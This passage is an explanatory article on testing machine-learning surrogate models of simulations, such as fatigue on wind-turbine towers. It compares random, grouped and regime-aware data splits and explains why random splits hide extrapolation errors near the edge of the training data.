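# Random and regime-aware data splits for testing machine-learning surrogates near the edge of their training data

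## What is a surrogate model, and what are the two ways of splitting its data?

A surrogate model, or surrogate, is a fast model trained on the inputs and outputs of a slow simulation or an expensive experiment and then used in its place. The design of floating wind turbines is a typical case. Wind and waves bend the tower back and forth, putting the steel through billions of stress cycles over a service life of 20 to 25 years, and each cycle adds a little fatigue damage. A simulator can compute the damage for one operating condition, meaning ten minutes of a given wind and sea. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *FLOATBench*, estimate that simulating one condition takes roughly an hour of processor time, and a single revision of the design involves thousands of conditions. They ran 6,468 simulations per tower, which would take one processor core about nine months. Comparing fifty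 tower shapes this way would take 37 years of core time.

The surrogate replaces the simulator in that loop. It takes a few numbers that describe the wind, the waves and the tower, and predicts the damage. Its advantage is speed. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of electronic power modules, simulating one case takes 2.9 hours on average, while a surrogate prediction takes milliseconds.

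The training data still cost money, though. Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, gives a formula for the number of predictions after which a surrogate has paid for itself:

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{solve}} - C_{\text{infer}}}$$

The numerator is the computation needed to produce the training data and train the surrogate. The denominator is the computation saved on each prediction, which is the amount one simulation needs minus the amount one surrogate evaluation needs. If training and prediction take almost no computation, $N^*$ is about the number of simulations in the training set, so a surrogate built from 2,000 simulations breaks even after about 2,000 predictions. Roohi estimates that design optimisation and similar studies may each need between 100 and 100,000 solutions, so the larger ones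 easily pass the break-even point. Because $N^*$ grows with the training set, developers have a reason to keep that set small, which leaves parts of the range thinly covered or empty.

Surrogate models are older than the current interest in machine learning. According to the textbook chapter *Historical Perspective*, the term "surrogate" comes from physics, applied mathematics and engineering, where people fitted "meta-models" to limited sets of simulations. "Emulator" means much the same thing. The classic surrogate is the Gaussian process, a statistical method from 1960s geostatistics that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees are now also used as surrogates.

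### Conditions, regimes and the edge of the data

The operating envelope is the range of physical conditions in which the modelled system is expected to work. For the turbine, it runs from the wind speed at which the rotor starts producing power, 3 metres per second, to the speed at which it shuts down, 25 metres per second, and includes the sea conditions that accompany those winds. A regime is a region of that envelope. It may be defined by a number, such as all winds above 20 metres per second, or by a change in the physics. In Roohi's field, gas flow in vacuum equipment, one regime gives way to another when molecules travel so far between collisions, relative to the size of the device, that the ordinary equations of fluid motion stop holding. A regime can also consist of all conditions beyond a certain distance from the training data.

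The training support is the region of input space that the training data cover. It may differ from the envelope, which is a property of the machine. Prediction between training points inside the support is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation.

With one input, the boundary lies at the lowest and highest training values. With several inputs, the common choice is the convex hull, which *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) uses. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the data points and every straight line between any two points in the region. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points.

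A hull can enclose a large hole in the training data, and this definition counts a condition in the middle of the hole as interpolation although no training point is near it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, reserve interpolation for regions where the data are dense enough. Inputs with very many dimensions cause a different problem. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about a hundred dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull, which would make nearly every prediction an extrapolation and the distinction useless. Two or three physical variables describe the turbine's weather, so the hull remains a sensible starting point in this case. Methods for labelling test points usually supplement the hull with some measure of distance.

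### What a test score estimates

Developers test a surrogate on data kept out of its training. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes the standard procedure. Developers fit the model to a training set, compare settings on a validation set, and use the test set only at the end. A model that merely repeated the answers in its training data would score perfectly on those data but predict nothing useful on new data. Tuning against the test set is a subtler version of the same mistake, because information about the test cases then influences the choice of settings.

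The test score is an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $x_i$ is the $i$-th test condition, $y_i$ is the simulator's answer for it, and $\ell$ measures the error, such as the squared difference. The score is meant to estimate the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over an unlimited number of new cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the conditions under which this estimate is valid: the test data must have played no part in building the model, must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and must be large enough in number.

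The expectation is taken only over that distribution. Engelke and colleagues write $\mathcal{P}$ for the distribution of the training data and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the distribution of the cases the model has to perform on, and point out that the usual theoretical guarantees require the two to be identical. The same model's expected error changes when $\mathcal{Q}$ changes.

Developers choose which simulations to run, so it is not obvious what population the test cases represent. Semenova (2025), in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, describes the usual sampling plans as random points, a regular grid, or designs that spread the points evenly through many dimensions. A score on a random sample of such runs is an average over the sampling plan, which may differ from an average over the weather, and differ even more from an average over the conditions a designer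 will ask about.

Cross-validation does not get around this, because its test data come from the same population as its training data. In the basic form, developers cut the data into $k$ parts, train $k$ times with a different part left out each time, and average the errors on the parts left out. This makes good use of scarce data. But Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that for ordinary linear regression, the result estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model in hand.

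### One grid, split three ways

Suppose developers have simulated a turbine at six wind speeds and five wave heights, which gives 30 combinations, or cells. Because turbulence is random, they run each cell six times with different gusts, for a total of 180 runs. (Ribeiro and colleagues use a larger grid of the same kind, with 22 wind speeds, seven wave heights for each wind speed, seven wave periods for each height, and six runs of every combination.) The developers want to test on a third of their data, or 60 runs.

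A random split assigns runs to training or testing by chance. Each cell has six runs, so on average four go to training and two to testing. The chance that even one cell on the grid has all six runs in the test set is about one in thirty. The random split therefore tests the surrogate on new gusts in conditions that almost certainly appear in its training data.

A grouped split keeps related rows together, either all in training or all in test. In scikit-learn's medical example, a model trained on several samples from each patient may learn the peculiarities of individual patients, which only a test on patients absent from training will reveal. On the wind grid, the natural group is the cell. The selection is still random, but it picks ten whole cells, with all six runs of each. Every run of the turbine simulator in *FLOATBench* yields 30 rows, one for each section of the tower. A split that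 kept only those 30 rows together would still leave other runs of the same wind and sea conditions in training. Ribeiro and colleagues keep all six runs of a condition on the same side of the split.

In a regime-aware split, the developers keep whole regimes out of training and report the test error separately for each. On this grid they might withhold all the runs at the highest wind speed and all those at the greatest wave height, which also comes to ten cells. In the grid below, G marks the test cells of one possible grouped split, and R marks those of the regime-aware split. The random split has no letter because its test runs come from nearly every cell.

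| Wave height | 4 m/s | 8 m/s | 12 m/s | 16 m/s | 20 m/s | 24 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | G, R | R | G, R | R | R | R |
| 4 m | – | G | – | – | G | R |
| 3 m | G | – | – | G | – | R |
| 2 m | – | – | G | – | – | G, R |
| 1 m | – | G | – | – | G | R |

Nine of the ten G cells have training cells on both sides, in their row or their column, so the surrogate can interpolate. Even the G cell at 24 metres per second and 2 metres lies between two training cells at the same wind speed. The tenth, in the top left corner, falls outside the convex hull of the remaining cells. A grouped split can therefore test extrapolation, but only by chance and in one or two cells.

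All ten R cells lie outside the hull of their training data, which stop at a wind speed of 20 metres per second and a wave height of 4 metres. In four of them only the wind is beyond the training range, in five only the waves are, and in the top right corner both are. Reporting errors separately for these three regimes would show the developers whether wind or waves cause the errors. The split as drawn does not test interpolation. Ribeiro and colleagues test it by withholding some middle levels of wind and waves as well as the extreme ones.

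The main contrast is between the random and the regime-aware split. Grouping is a precaution that can be used with either. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), who reviewed four decades of writing on evaluation in language processing, observe in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* that the split determines which kind of generalisation a test measures, and that the right choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), one first has to decide whether the task for a given data set calls for interpolation, extrapolation or both.

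### Why surrogates end up near the edge

An operator who uses a surrogate to track wear on a turbine in ordinary weather will mostly need predictions near the middle of the range covered by the training data. Designers, however, want something better than what they already have, and Roohi classes design exploration and optimisation as work at or beyond the boundary of the data.

Optimisation software makes this worse. It evaluates thousands of candidates on the surrogate and keeps the best. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) points out that the search thereby changes the distribution of inputs on which the surrogate has to perform, and shifts it towards designs that are rare or absent in the training data and whose errors happen to be favourable. *WingBench* (2026) sets out the statistics, known as the optimiser's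 curse. Write the surrogate's score for design $i$ as $s_i = y_i + \epsilon_i$, the true score plus an error that averages zero whatever the true score. The design $i^*$ with the highest $s_i$ owes its place partly to a high $y_i$ and partly to a lucky $\epsilon_i$, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\,[s_{i^*} - y_{i^*}] \geq 0$$

The gap grows with the number of candidates and with the variance of the errors. In a hypothetical example, if a hundred designs are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the apparent winner will look about 5 per cent better than it is. If ten of the hundred lie beyond the training data, where the errors are five times as large, the winner will almost always be one of those ten, and its score will be about 15 per cent too high.

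In microwave circuit design, *HFORD* (2026) uses the term "optimization illusion" for cases where a surrogate with good accuracy on held-out data predicts that a design meets its target, but a full simulation shows that it misses. Sometimes the designer cannot list in advance the conditions that will matter. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) treats an aircraft's shape and control together. The aircraft's manoeuvres determine where the surrogate must be accurate, and they change whenever the shape does.

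The edge of the training data also matters for safety. Engineers set margins by the extreme conditions that a structure has to survive, and these are scarce in any data set because they are rare in the world. Engelke and colleagues stress that such events have a low probability but are bound to happen in the long run. For example, a sea state with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any one year has a 22 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 25 years. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even in less extreme weather, real winds and waves routinely fall at the boundary of the conditions the developers sampled.

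So people often test a surrogate under some conditions and use it under others. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this kind of inference as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where a measured score $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. Their statistical conditions are enough to infer from a random-split score that the surrogate will do well on new cases like the old ones. Inferring that it will do well in a gale outside its training data requires a further assumption about the physics or the model, because there are no data from that region. The main question is when such an assumption holds, so that a good random-split score justifies trusting the surrogate near the edge of its training data.

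## Why does a random split miss failures at the edge of the data?

A surrogate can get an excellent score on a random split and still fail just outside its training data, for three reasons. Hardly any test points lie outside the training data. Many of the test points inside it are nearly identical to training points. Finally, different models can make almost the same predictions inside the data and very different ones outside it, so we can't distinguish them by testing inside the data.

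### Few test points lie outside

Take a single input, such as wind speed, and suppose that developers draw $n$ training values and one test value independently from the same continuous distribution. Nothing sets the test value apart from the others, so in a ranking of all $n+1$ values it is equally likely to take any place. It comes out highest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and lowest with the same probability, which gives

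$$P(\text{outside the training range}) = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

With 999 training values, the chance that a new value falls outside their range is 0.2 per cent, whatever the shape of the distribution. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026) give the more general result behind this figure in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*. The $n$ training values cut the line into $n+1$ gaps, and on average a new value has the same chance, $1/(n+1)$, of landing in each. Only the two end gaps lie outside the range.

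Collecting more data does not increase the number of test points expected outside the training range. If developers keep 80 per cent of the data for training, that number is about one half, whether the data set has a hundred rows or a million. The highest and lowest values each have an 80 per cent chance of going into training, so about 64 per cent of random splits have no test point outside the range. On a regular grid, the chance of testing beyond the edge almost disappears. In the earlier example of 180 turbine runs, the training data would stop short of 24 metres per second only if all 30 runs at that speed went into the test set, and the probability of that is less than one in a hundred trillion.

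The few test points that do fall outside the training range are usually only just outside it. If the inputs are spread evenly over a fixed range, the average overshoot is $1/(n+2)$ of that range, or 0.1 per cent for $n = 999$ training values. Inputs with a long tail can overshoot much further. For an exponential distribution, a new record high exceeds the old one by about 15 per cent of the training range on average. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, treat extrapolation as prediction beyond the range of the sample, which may be needed even when the distribution stays the same. For example, even if the distribution of storms never changes, the next storm may be stronger than any on record, but a random test set will rarely contain such a storm.

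Averaging then hides what little evidence there is. Suppose the surrogate's error is 2 per cent inside the training range and 40 per cent outside it. The expected score is

$$0.998 \times 2\% + 0.002 \times 40\% \approx 2.08\%$$

When error at the edge increases twentyfold, the score rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and in most splits it does not rise at all.

With several inputs, the chance that a test point is outside the range of at least one of them is somewhat larger, but no more than $2d/(n+1)$ for $d$ inputs. For five inputs and 999 training points, that is 1 per cent. (More points fall outside the convex hull, which is a stricter boundary.)

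### Near-copies on both sides of the split

A random split also makes the test points inside the range too easy. Simulation data come in groups of related points: successive steps of a parameter sweep, repeated runs of one condition, or successive moments of one run. Suppose a sweep computes $y = x^2$ at 101 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and the developers withhold some at random. A lookup table that returns the nearest training point's value will be wrong by at most 0.02 wherever an adjacent point is in training. It would pass the test, although it contains no information about the curve beyond its stored points.

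Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, measured the effect on a surrogate of the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body. They ran 1,280 simulations of patients on a ventilator, varying seven inputs such as heart rate, breath volume and oxygen concentration. The inputs followed 20 trajectories of eight points each, and each step along a trajectory normally changed only one input. The team simulated the same 160 points for every combination of four levels of lung disease and two bodies, one male and one female. They then trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on the 663 runs that passed their quality checks.

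Nanini and colleagues scored these forests in two ways. Each tree trains on a random resample of the rows, which leaves some rows out, and the "out-of-bag" score tests each row only on the trees that did not train on it, so it works like a random split. For the second score, they withheld four whole trajectories at a time, across all eight combinations of disease and body, and trained on the other sixteen. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in each output that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect.

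| Output | Out-of-bag $R^2$ | $R^2$ with whole trajectories withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered breath volume | 0.9998 | 0.9995 |
| Heart rate | 0.9964 | 0.9917 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 0.9952 | 0.9402 |
| Blood oxygen saturation | 0.9578 | 0.8736 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in the blood | 0.9601 | 0.8734 |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | 0.9494 | 0.8716 |

For breath volume and heart rate, the gap is tiny. According to Nanini and colleagues, a single input almost determines each of these outputs, so a near-copy helps the forest little. The blood gases depend on several inputs jointly, and their out-of-bag score is too high by about 0.08. For pressure, the score is still high at 0.94, but the unexplained share of the variation rises from 0.5 to 6 per cent, a factor of twelve. Some of the gap may arise because the forests in the second test trained on a fifth less data. The withheld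 trajectories also use the same four levels of each input as the rest, so the scores drop even though no input leaves its training range. A grouped split therefore corrects the score for near-copies but provides little information about what happens beyond the edge.

Similar leaks occur elsewhere. *Machine-learning-enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data* (2025), a study of friction simulated atom by atom, warns that a random split would put very similar material structures from different simulation times in both the training and test sets, so the test would measure recognition rather than generalisation. Leaks can also change which model looks best. On a set of biological sequences, *Refnd* (2026) reports that predicted and true values had a correlation of 0.66 for a neural network and 0.60 for a linear model under a random split. A stricter split,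 which keeps similar sequences on the same side, lowered both to about 0.51, with the linear model slightly ahead, so the neural network had apparently gained more from having similar sequences in both sets.

The effect is not always so large. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, Shulman (2026) trained neural networks to predict the motion of a 27-gram drone from short windows of recorded flight. In one version, all training windows came from flights outside the test set. In the other, Shulman replaced a quarter of the training windows with windows from the test flights, and nine in ten of the replacements lay inside a stretch of flight that the test covered. The leak lowered the position error one second ahead from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, or 12 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference just included zero, so the result failed the criterion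 Shulman had fixed in advance. The intervals for predictions half a second and two seconds ahead excluded zero. An earlier, less controlled version of the experiment had shown a large gap, which is a reason to be cautious about leakage estimates from comparisons that also change the amount of training data.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, lists two warning signs of this problem. The model may score far higher on randomly chosen rows than on whole withheld subjects, or test rows may have almost perfect matches in the training set. The guide recommends a grouped split as the remedy.

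Near-copies also make the surrogate look accurate at the edge of the data. A random split of the turbine grid puts about ten of the thirty runs at 24 metres per second in the test set and the other twenty in the training set. A developer who plots the error against wind speed will find a low error at the highest wind speed and may conclude that the surrogate is accurate in strong winds generally, although every wind speed in the test set also appeared in training.

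### How models behave beyond their data

Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$, and developers train several models on many points between 0 and 1. They can all fit the curve closely there, but at $x = 1.5$, where the true value is 2.25, the models give different predictions.

A regression tree divides the inputs into intervals and predicts the average training value in each. The last interval has no upper limit, so it also covers every $x$ beyond the training data. At 1.5 the tree therefore makes the same prediction as it does just below 1, which is close to 1.0. Averaging many trees does not change this. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolation validation (EV)*, trained eleven kinds of model on inputs from 400 to 1,000 and tested them from 20 to 400 and from 1,000 to 1,400. Outside the training range, all four tree-based methods and a nearest-neighbour method predicted a horizontal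 line, with an $R^2$ of 0, however the researchers tuned them. Inside the range, their $R^2$ was close to 1. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) point out in *Engression* that a flat prediction is sometimes useful because it never leaves the range of values observed in training.

Many neural networks extrapolate in a straight line. The most common building block, the ReLU unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. A network of such units with one input produces a chain of straight segments, the last of which continues indefinitely. Suppose the true curve is $x^2$ and the training data end at $x = 1$. If the last segment matches the curve's value and slope there, which are 1 and 2, the prediction at $x = 1.5$ is $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.0$, while the true value is 2.25. The error is $(x-1)^2$, which is under 1 per cent of the true value at $x = 1.1$ and 11 per cent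 at $x = 1.5$.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that training tends to keep the last kink from lying far outside the data, although in principle it could. They proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin, and they gave a rate of convergence. In experiments with ordinary networks of different depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions outside the training range, so these networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

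More data from the same range would not fix this. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks of twelve ReLU units to $x^2$ and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the data range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mainly improved the placement of the kinks, and the fit beyond the data was still one straight segment.

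Networks built from other units behave differently. Those built from tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, approach a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). A network may not behave like its individual units, though. The GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side and rises on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network diverged on both sides.

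A Gaussian process makes its predictions from the similarity between a new input and each training input. In a common version, with a constant mean $m$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x) = m + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The weights $w_i$ come from fitting the training data, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. As $x$ moves away from the data, every exponential shrinks towards zero and only $m$ remains. If the developers set $m$ to the average of the training outputs, which for evenly spread inputs is $\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = 1/3$, the prediction falls towards 0.33 while the true curve rises. With a length scale of 0.1 and training points about 0.1 apart, the prediction reaches about 0.33 by $x = 1.5$. It can follow the curve well past the edge before turning back towards 0.33 if the length scale is much longer.

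| Model, trained on 0 to 1 | Beyond the data it | At $x=1.5$ (truth 2.25) | At $x=3$ (truth 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | repeats its last value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ReLU network, ideal edge slope | keeps the slope at the edge | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian process, constant mean, short length scale | returns to the training average | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the tuned Gaussian process and neural network stayed close to the true values outside the training range. This seems to contradict the table, but their test functions were easy to extrapolate. Even the one they call nonlinear is almost linear, because it is a sum of the inputs plus one very small square-root term. Good extrapolation on these functions is little evidence of how well the models would extrapolate a load that grows with the square of the wind speed.

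### What would justify extrapolation

The training data alone cannot settle which of these predictions is right. Consider the functions

$$g_c(x) = x^2 + c\,\max(0,\,x-1)^2$$

For every value of $c$, the function equals $x^2$ up to $x = 1$, so any training set or random test set from that range fits all of these functions equally well. At $x = 1.5$ the value is $2.25 + 0.25c$, which can be any number, depending on $c$. If $c = -1$, the curve beyond 1 is the straight line $2x - 1$, and the network's prediction is exactly right everywhere. If $c = -5$, the value at 1.5 is 1.0, as the tree predicts. Any guarantee beyond the data therefore depends on an added assumption, as Engelke and colleagues stress. Recent work has looked for assumptions weaker than knowing the formula.

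Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the function behaves no more extremely outside the data than inside. The first-order version applies this assumption to the slope. The slope of $x^2$ between 0 and 1 ranges from 0 to 2, so from a value of 1 at the edge, the function could stay flat or climb at a slope of up to 2. At 1.5 it must then lie between 1.0, the tree's prediction, and 2.0, the straight line's prediction. The true value of 2.25 is outside these bounds because the slope keeps growing and reaches 3 at that point. The second-order version limits the curvature instead. The curvature of $x^2$ is constant, so the two bounds meet at exactly 2.25. For $x^3$, however, the second-order bounds at 1.5 are 2.5 and 3.25, and the true value is 3.375. The bounds are therefore reliable only if the chosen order suits the function,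 which is an assumption about the physics.

Noise in the inputs can also provide information about the function beyond the edge of the training data. The usual statistical model is $Y = g(X) + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ is added to the output, so every observation reflects $g$ at an input inside the training range. Shen and Meinshausen study $Y = g(X + \eta)$, where the noise shifts the input before $g$ is applied. If the recorded input is 0.95 and the noise adds 0.2, the output for $g(x) = x^2$ is $1.15^2$, or about 1.32, which reflects the curve beyond 1. Their method, engression, trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of outputs at each input, because an average would lose this information. They prove that it can extrapolate when $g$ is strictly monotone (always rising or always falling), and that more noise helps. Wind readings from an instrument some way from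 the turbine might fit this model. A deterministic simulator run at exactly the chosen inputs would not, because no noise shifts them.

The progression method of Buriticá and Engelke relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. They transform the input and the output so that both follow the same standard distribution. They assume that on this scale the median output changes almost linearly with the input at the edge of the data, even if the relationship is complicated elsewhere. The method fits a straight line to the most extreme training points, extends it, and transforms the result back. The assumption holds for a broad class of models with random noise, including the one behind engression. The theory concerns quantities without a fixed upper limit, so it suits observed weather better than an input that developers sampled evenly between two chosen values.

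Engineers often have stronger information from the physics. A developer who expects a load to grow with the square of the wind speed can give the surrogate the squared speed as an input, which makes the target linear in that input. Xu and colleagues proved that wide ReLU networks learn linear targets correctly even far from the data, provided the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, holding just one input constant during training prevented this, and parameter sweeps often hold inputs constant. Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its data only if it computes the same structure as the process that produced the data. That standard is reasonable for exact answers but stricter than most designers need, since an error of under 1 per cent a short way past the edge may be acceptable.

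Developers can partly check such assumptions by withholding the outer part of the data they already have. Suppose they train on $x$ from 0 to 0.7 and test at 1.0, where the true value is 1. The tree predicts 0.49, the straight continuation 0.91 and the Gaussian process, once it has returned to its mean, 0.16. The first-order bounds run from 0.49 to 0.91 and exclude the true value. From this the developers can infer that the slope is still rising and that they need at least the second-order version. A random split of the same data would not have shown this. But the check only covers values up to $x = 1$, so it cannot distinguish between the functions $g_c$, which differ only beyond that point.

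## How is a regime-aware split built?

Developers can build a regime-aware split with a threshold on one input, or with distances and clusters when there are many inputs. FLOATBench, the wind-turbine benchmark of Ribeiro and colleagues, labels each test point by where it lies relative to the training data.

### A cut-off on one parameter

The simplest regime-aware split needs only a parameter with ordered values, such as speed or temperature. Developers set a threshold, train on one side of it and test on the other. Roohi recommends withholding the extreme values of each parameter and reporting separate errors for those extremes, for values inside the range, and for new geometries.

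If the threshold is a quantile, the test set can be the same size as in a random split. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026), which predicts the resonances of single and paired resonators, sets the threshold at the 80 per cent quantile. With 10,000 samples, that gives 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, as in the paper's random split. For one parameter of the paired resonators, the difficult cases lie at small values, so the test set is the lowest 20 per cent. Developers therefore have to know which end of the range is difficult, or test both.

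A cut-off tests different things depending on the physics. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) applies a cut-off to each of two kinds of flow. The first is a liquid film driven by a rotating wafer, and the test set is the 15 cases with the highest rotation rates. The film's equations are linear in the speed of its boundary, so faster rotation mainly rescales the flows in the training data. The second is a wake that sheds vortices, and the test set is the 200 cases with the fastest inflow. Their Reynolds numbers, which compare the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, are at least 273. In the wake, a higher speed changes the motion itself. A surrogate could therefore pass the film test by learning a simple proportionality that would not help it predict the wake.

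Each cut-off also tests only one direction. A surrogate that predicts accurately in stronger winds than it was trained on may still fail in higher waves, so developers need a separate split, and a separately trained model, for each end of each parameter they care about.

### Leaving out one level at a time

Many simulation campaigns use only a few values of a parameter, so developers can withhold each value in turn and train a model on the rest. *Field-level prediction of mid-plane stress tensor fields in concrete target penetration* (2026) describes this procedure for a surrogate of impacts on concrete at 100, 135, 165 and 200 metres per second.

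Averaging the scores from the four tests would mix interpolation with extrapolation. When the developers withhold 135 metres per second, the training data contain both 100 and 165, so the surrogate interpolates across a gap of 65. When they withhold 200, it extrapolates 35 beyond the highest training speed. Scores for the end levels therefore belong in a separate column from scores for the inner ones. The concrete study's main surrogate never trains on the 200 level, so that level tests extrapolation.

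### Training on the centre, testing on the periphery

A surrogate with twenty inputs has forty ends to withhold. A centre-to-periphery split avoids this by reducing each design to one number, its distance from the middle of the data. Liu, Shen and Li (2026), in *Physical-state supervision for design-only Gaussian process surrogates of implosion simulations*, used such a split on 1,987 simulated implosions of fusion fuel capsules. For a design $x$ with $d$ inputs, the radius is

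$$r_x = \left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}\right)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

Here $m_j$ is the median of input $j$ over the whole database, and $s_j$ is its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values. Dividing by $s_j$ stops inputs measured on large scales from dominating the sum. With $d = 20$, Liu and colleagues drew their training designs from the inner 60 per cent and tested on the outer 20 per cent, 398 designs. They dropped the band in between so that no test design lies next to the training region. The formula uses the test designs' inputs but not their outputs, so it does not leak the values the surrogate has to predict.

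The shape of the sampled region affects what this split tests. *Interpretable AI-Assisted Early Reliability Prediction for a Two-Parameter Parallel Root-Finding Scheme* (Carpentieri, Velichko and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distance on a grid of 60 by 60 parameter settings. On a square grid, the inner 60 per cent of points form a disc that reaches 87 per cent of the way from the centre to each side. The outer 20 per cent lie in four regions around the corners that taper towards the middle of each side. In about four fifths of these test settings, both parameters are more than halfway from the centre to the edge of their range. A split with those proportions therefore tests relatively few settings that combine an extreme value of one parameter with a middling value of the other.

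With many inputs, the periphery is hardly farther out than the centre. Suppose 20 inputs are independent and evenly spread. The largest possible radius is then 1, but the inner 60 per cent of designs have a radius below about 0.59, and the outer 20 per cent begin at about 0.62. The radius averages twenty squared deviations, and such an average varies little from one design to the next. This may be why Liu and colleagues found almost no difference for their basic Gaussian process, whose mean squared error was 0.204 on the random split and 0.199 on the outer designs. (The output may also be easier to predict there.)

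For a second database of 3,000 capsules, they instead withheld the 600 with the largest physical outer radius. The advantage of a cut-off on a single quantity is that an engineer knows what is new about the test designs.

### Leaving out one cluster at a time

Some data sets have no meaningful centre. A database of materials, for example, consists of chemical families, and researchers want to know whether a model can predict a family absent from its training data. They could withhold all the copper-oxide superconductors and test on those. If the families are unlabelled, a clustering algorithm can supply the groups.

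Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022) studied the usual version, which uses the K-means algorithm, in *Random projections and kernelised leave one cluster out cross validation*. The user chooses the number of clusters, $K$. K-means places $K$ centres at random, assigns each data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Each cluster then serves once as the test set. No value of $K$ is obviously right, so Durdy and colleagues used every value from 2 to 10 and averaged the scores. This requires training $2 + 3 + \dots + 10 = 54$ models, one for each cluster.

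The clusters also depend on which features describe the materials, because K-means groups points by their distance in those features. The features used for clustering can differ from the ones the model trains on. Developers of an engineering surrogate could cluster on the physical conditions alone, which would make the groups easier to interpret. K-means starts from random centres, so other researchers can repeat the test exactly only if the developers publish the clusters.

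Cluster sizes can differ by orders of magnitude. If one of ten clusters holds 90 per cent of the data, the model tested on it trains on only the remaining 10 per cent, and its error may come from the shortage of data rather than the novelty of the cluster. Durdy and colleagues reduced the problem by transforming each feature $x$ to $\exp(-\gamma x^2)$, with $\gamma = 1$, before clustering. This made cluster sizes more even on average, though it distorts the distances between points.

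Even moderately uneven clusters make it hard to control the size of the training set. In a tutorial for astartes, a Python package for splitting data, the user asks for half of a 77-item fast-food menu as training data and gets 62 per cent, because the software keeps each cluster whole. The package also offers sphere exclusion, in which the user sets the cluster radius instead of the number of clusters.

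A withheld cluster may also lie in the middle of the others, and the test then measures interpolation across a gap. Catania, Guerra and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, checked how unusual their test sets were. They trained a classifier to distinguish real training rows from rows with shuffled values, then counted the test rows that it judged unlike the training data. On records of network traffic, these rows made up 1 per cent of the test set for a random split, 6 per cent when they withheld whole recordings and 17 per cent when they withheld clusters. This check works for any split, but it does not show in which direction the test points differ.

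### Labelling each test point

FLOATBench withholds conditions first and labels them afterwards. Ribeiro and colleagues trained on 18 of the 22 wind speeds, four of the seven wave heights and four of the seven wave periods. For each variable, they withheld the lowest value, the highest and one or two in between. A condition goes into training only if none of its three values is withheld, which leaves $18 \times 4 \times 4 = 288$ of the 1,078 conditions. The other 790 form the test set and have one, two or three withheld values.

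Ribeiro and colleagues sorted these conditions into regimes by running a labelling algorithm twice. The first run used the mean and standard deviation of the wind speed over the ten minutes, and the second used the height and period of the waves. Each run had four steps.

1. Standardise the inputs, usually by subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its standard deviation, so that metres and seconds become comparable.
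2. Find the distance from each training point to its nearest training neighbour. The average of these distances is the spacing, $s$.
3. For each test point $x$, find the distance to the nearest training point and divide it by the spacing:

$$\hat{d}(x) = \frac{\min_{y \in \text{training}} \lVert x - y \rVert}{s}$$

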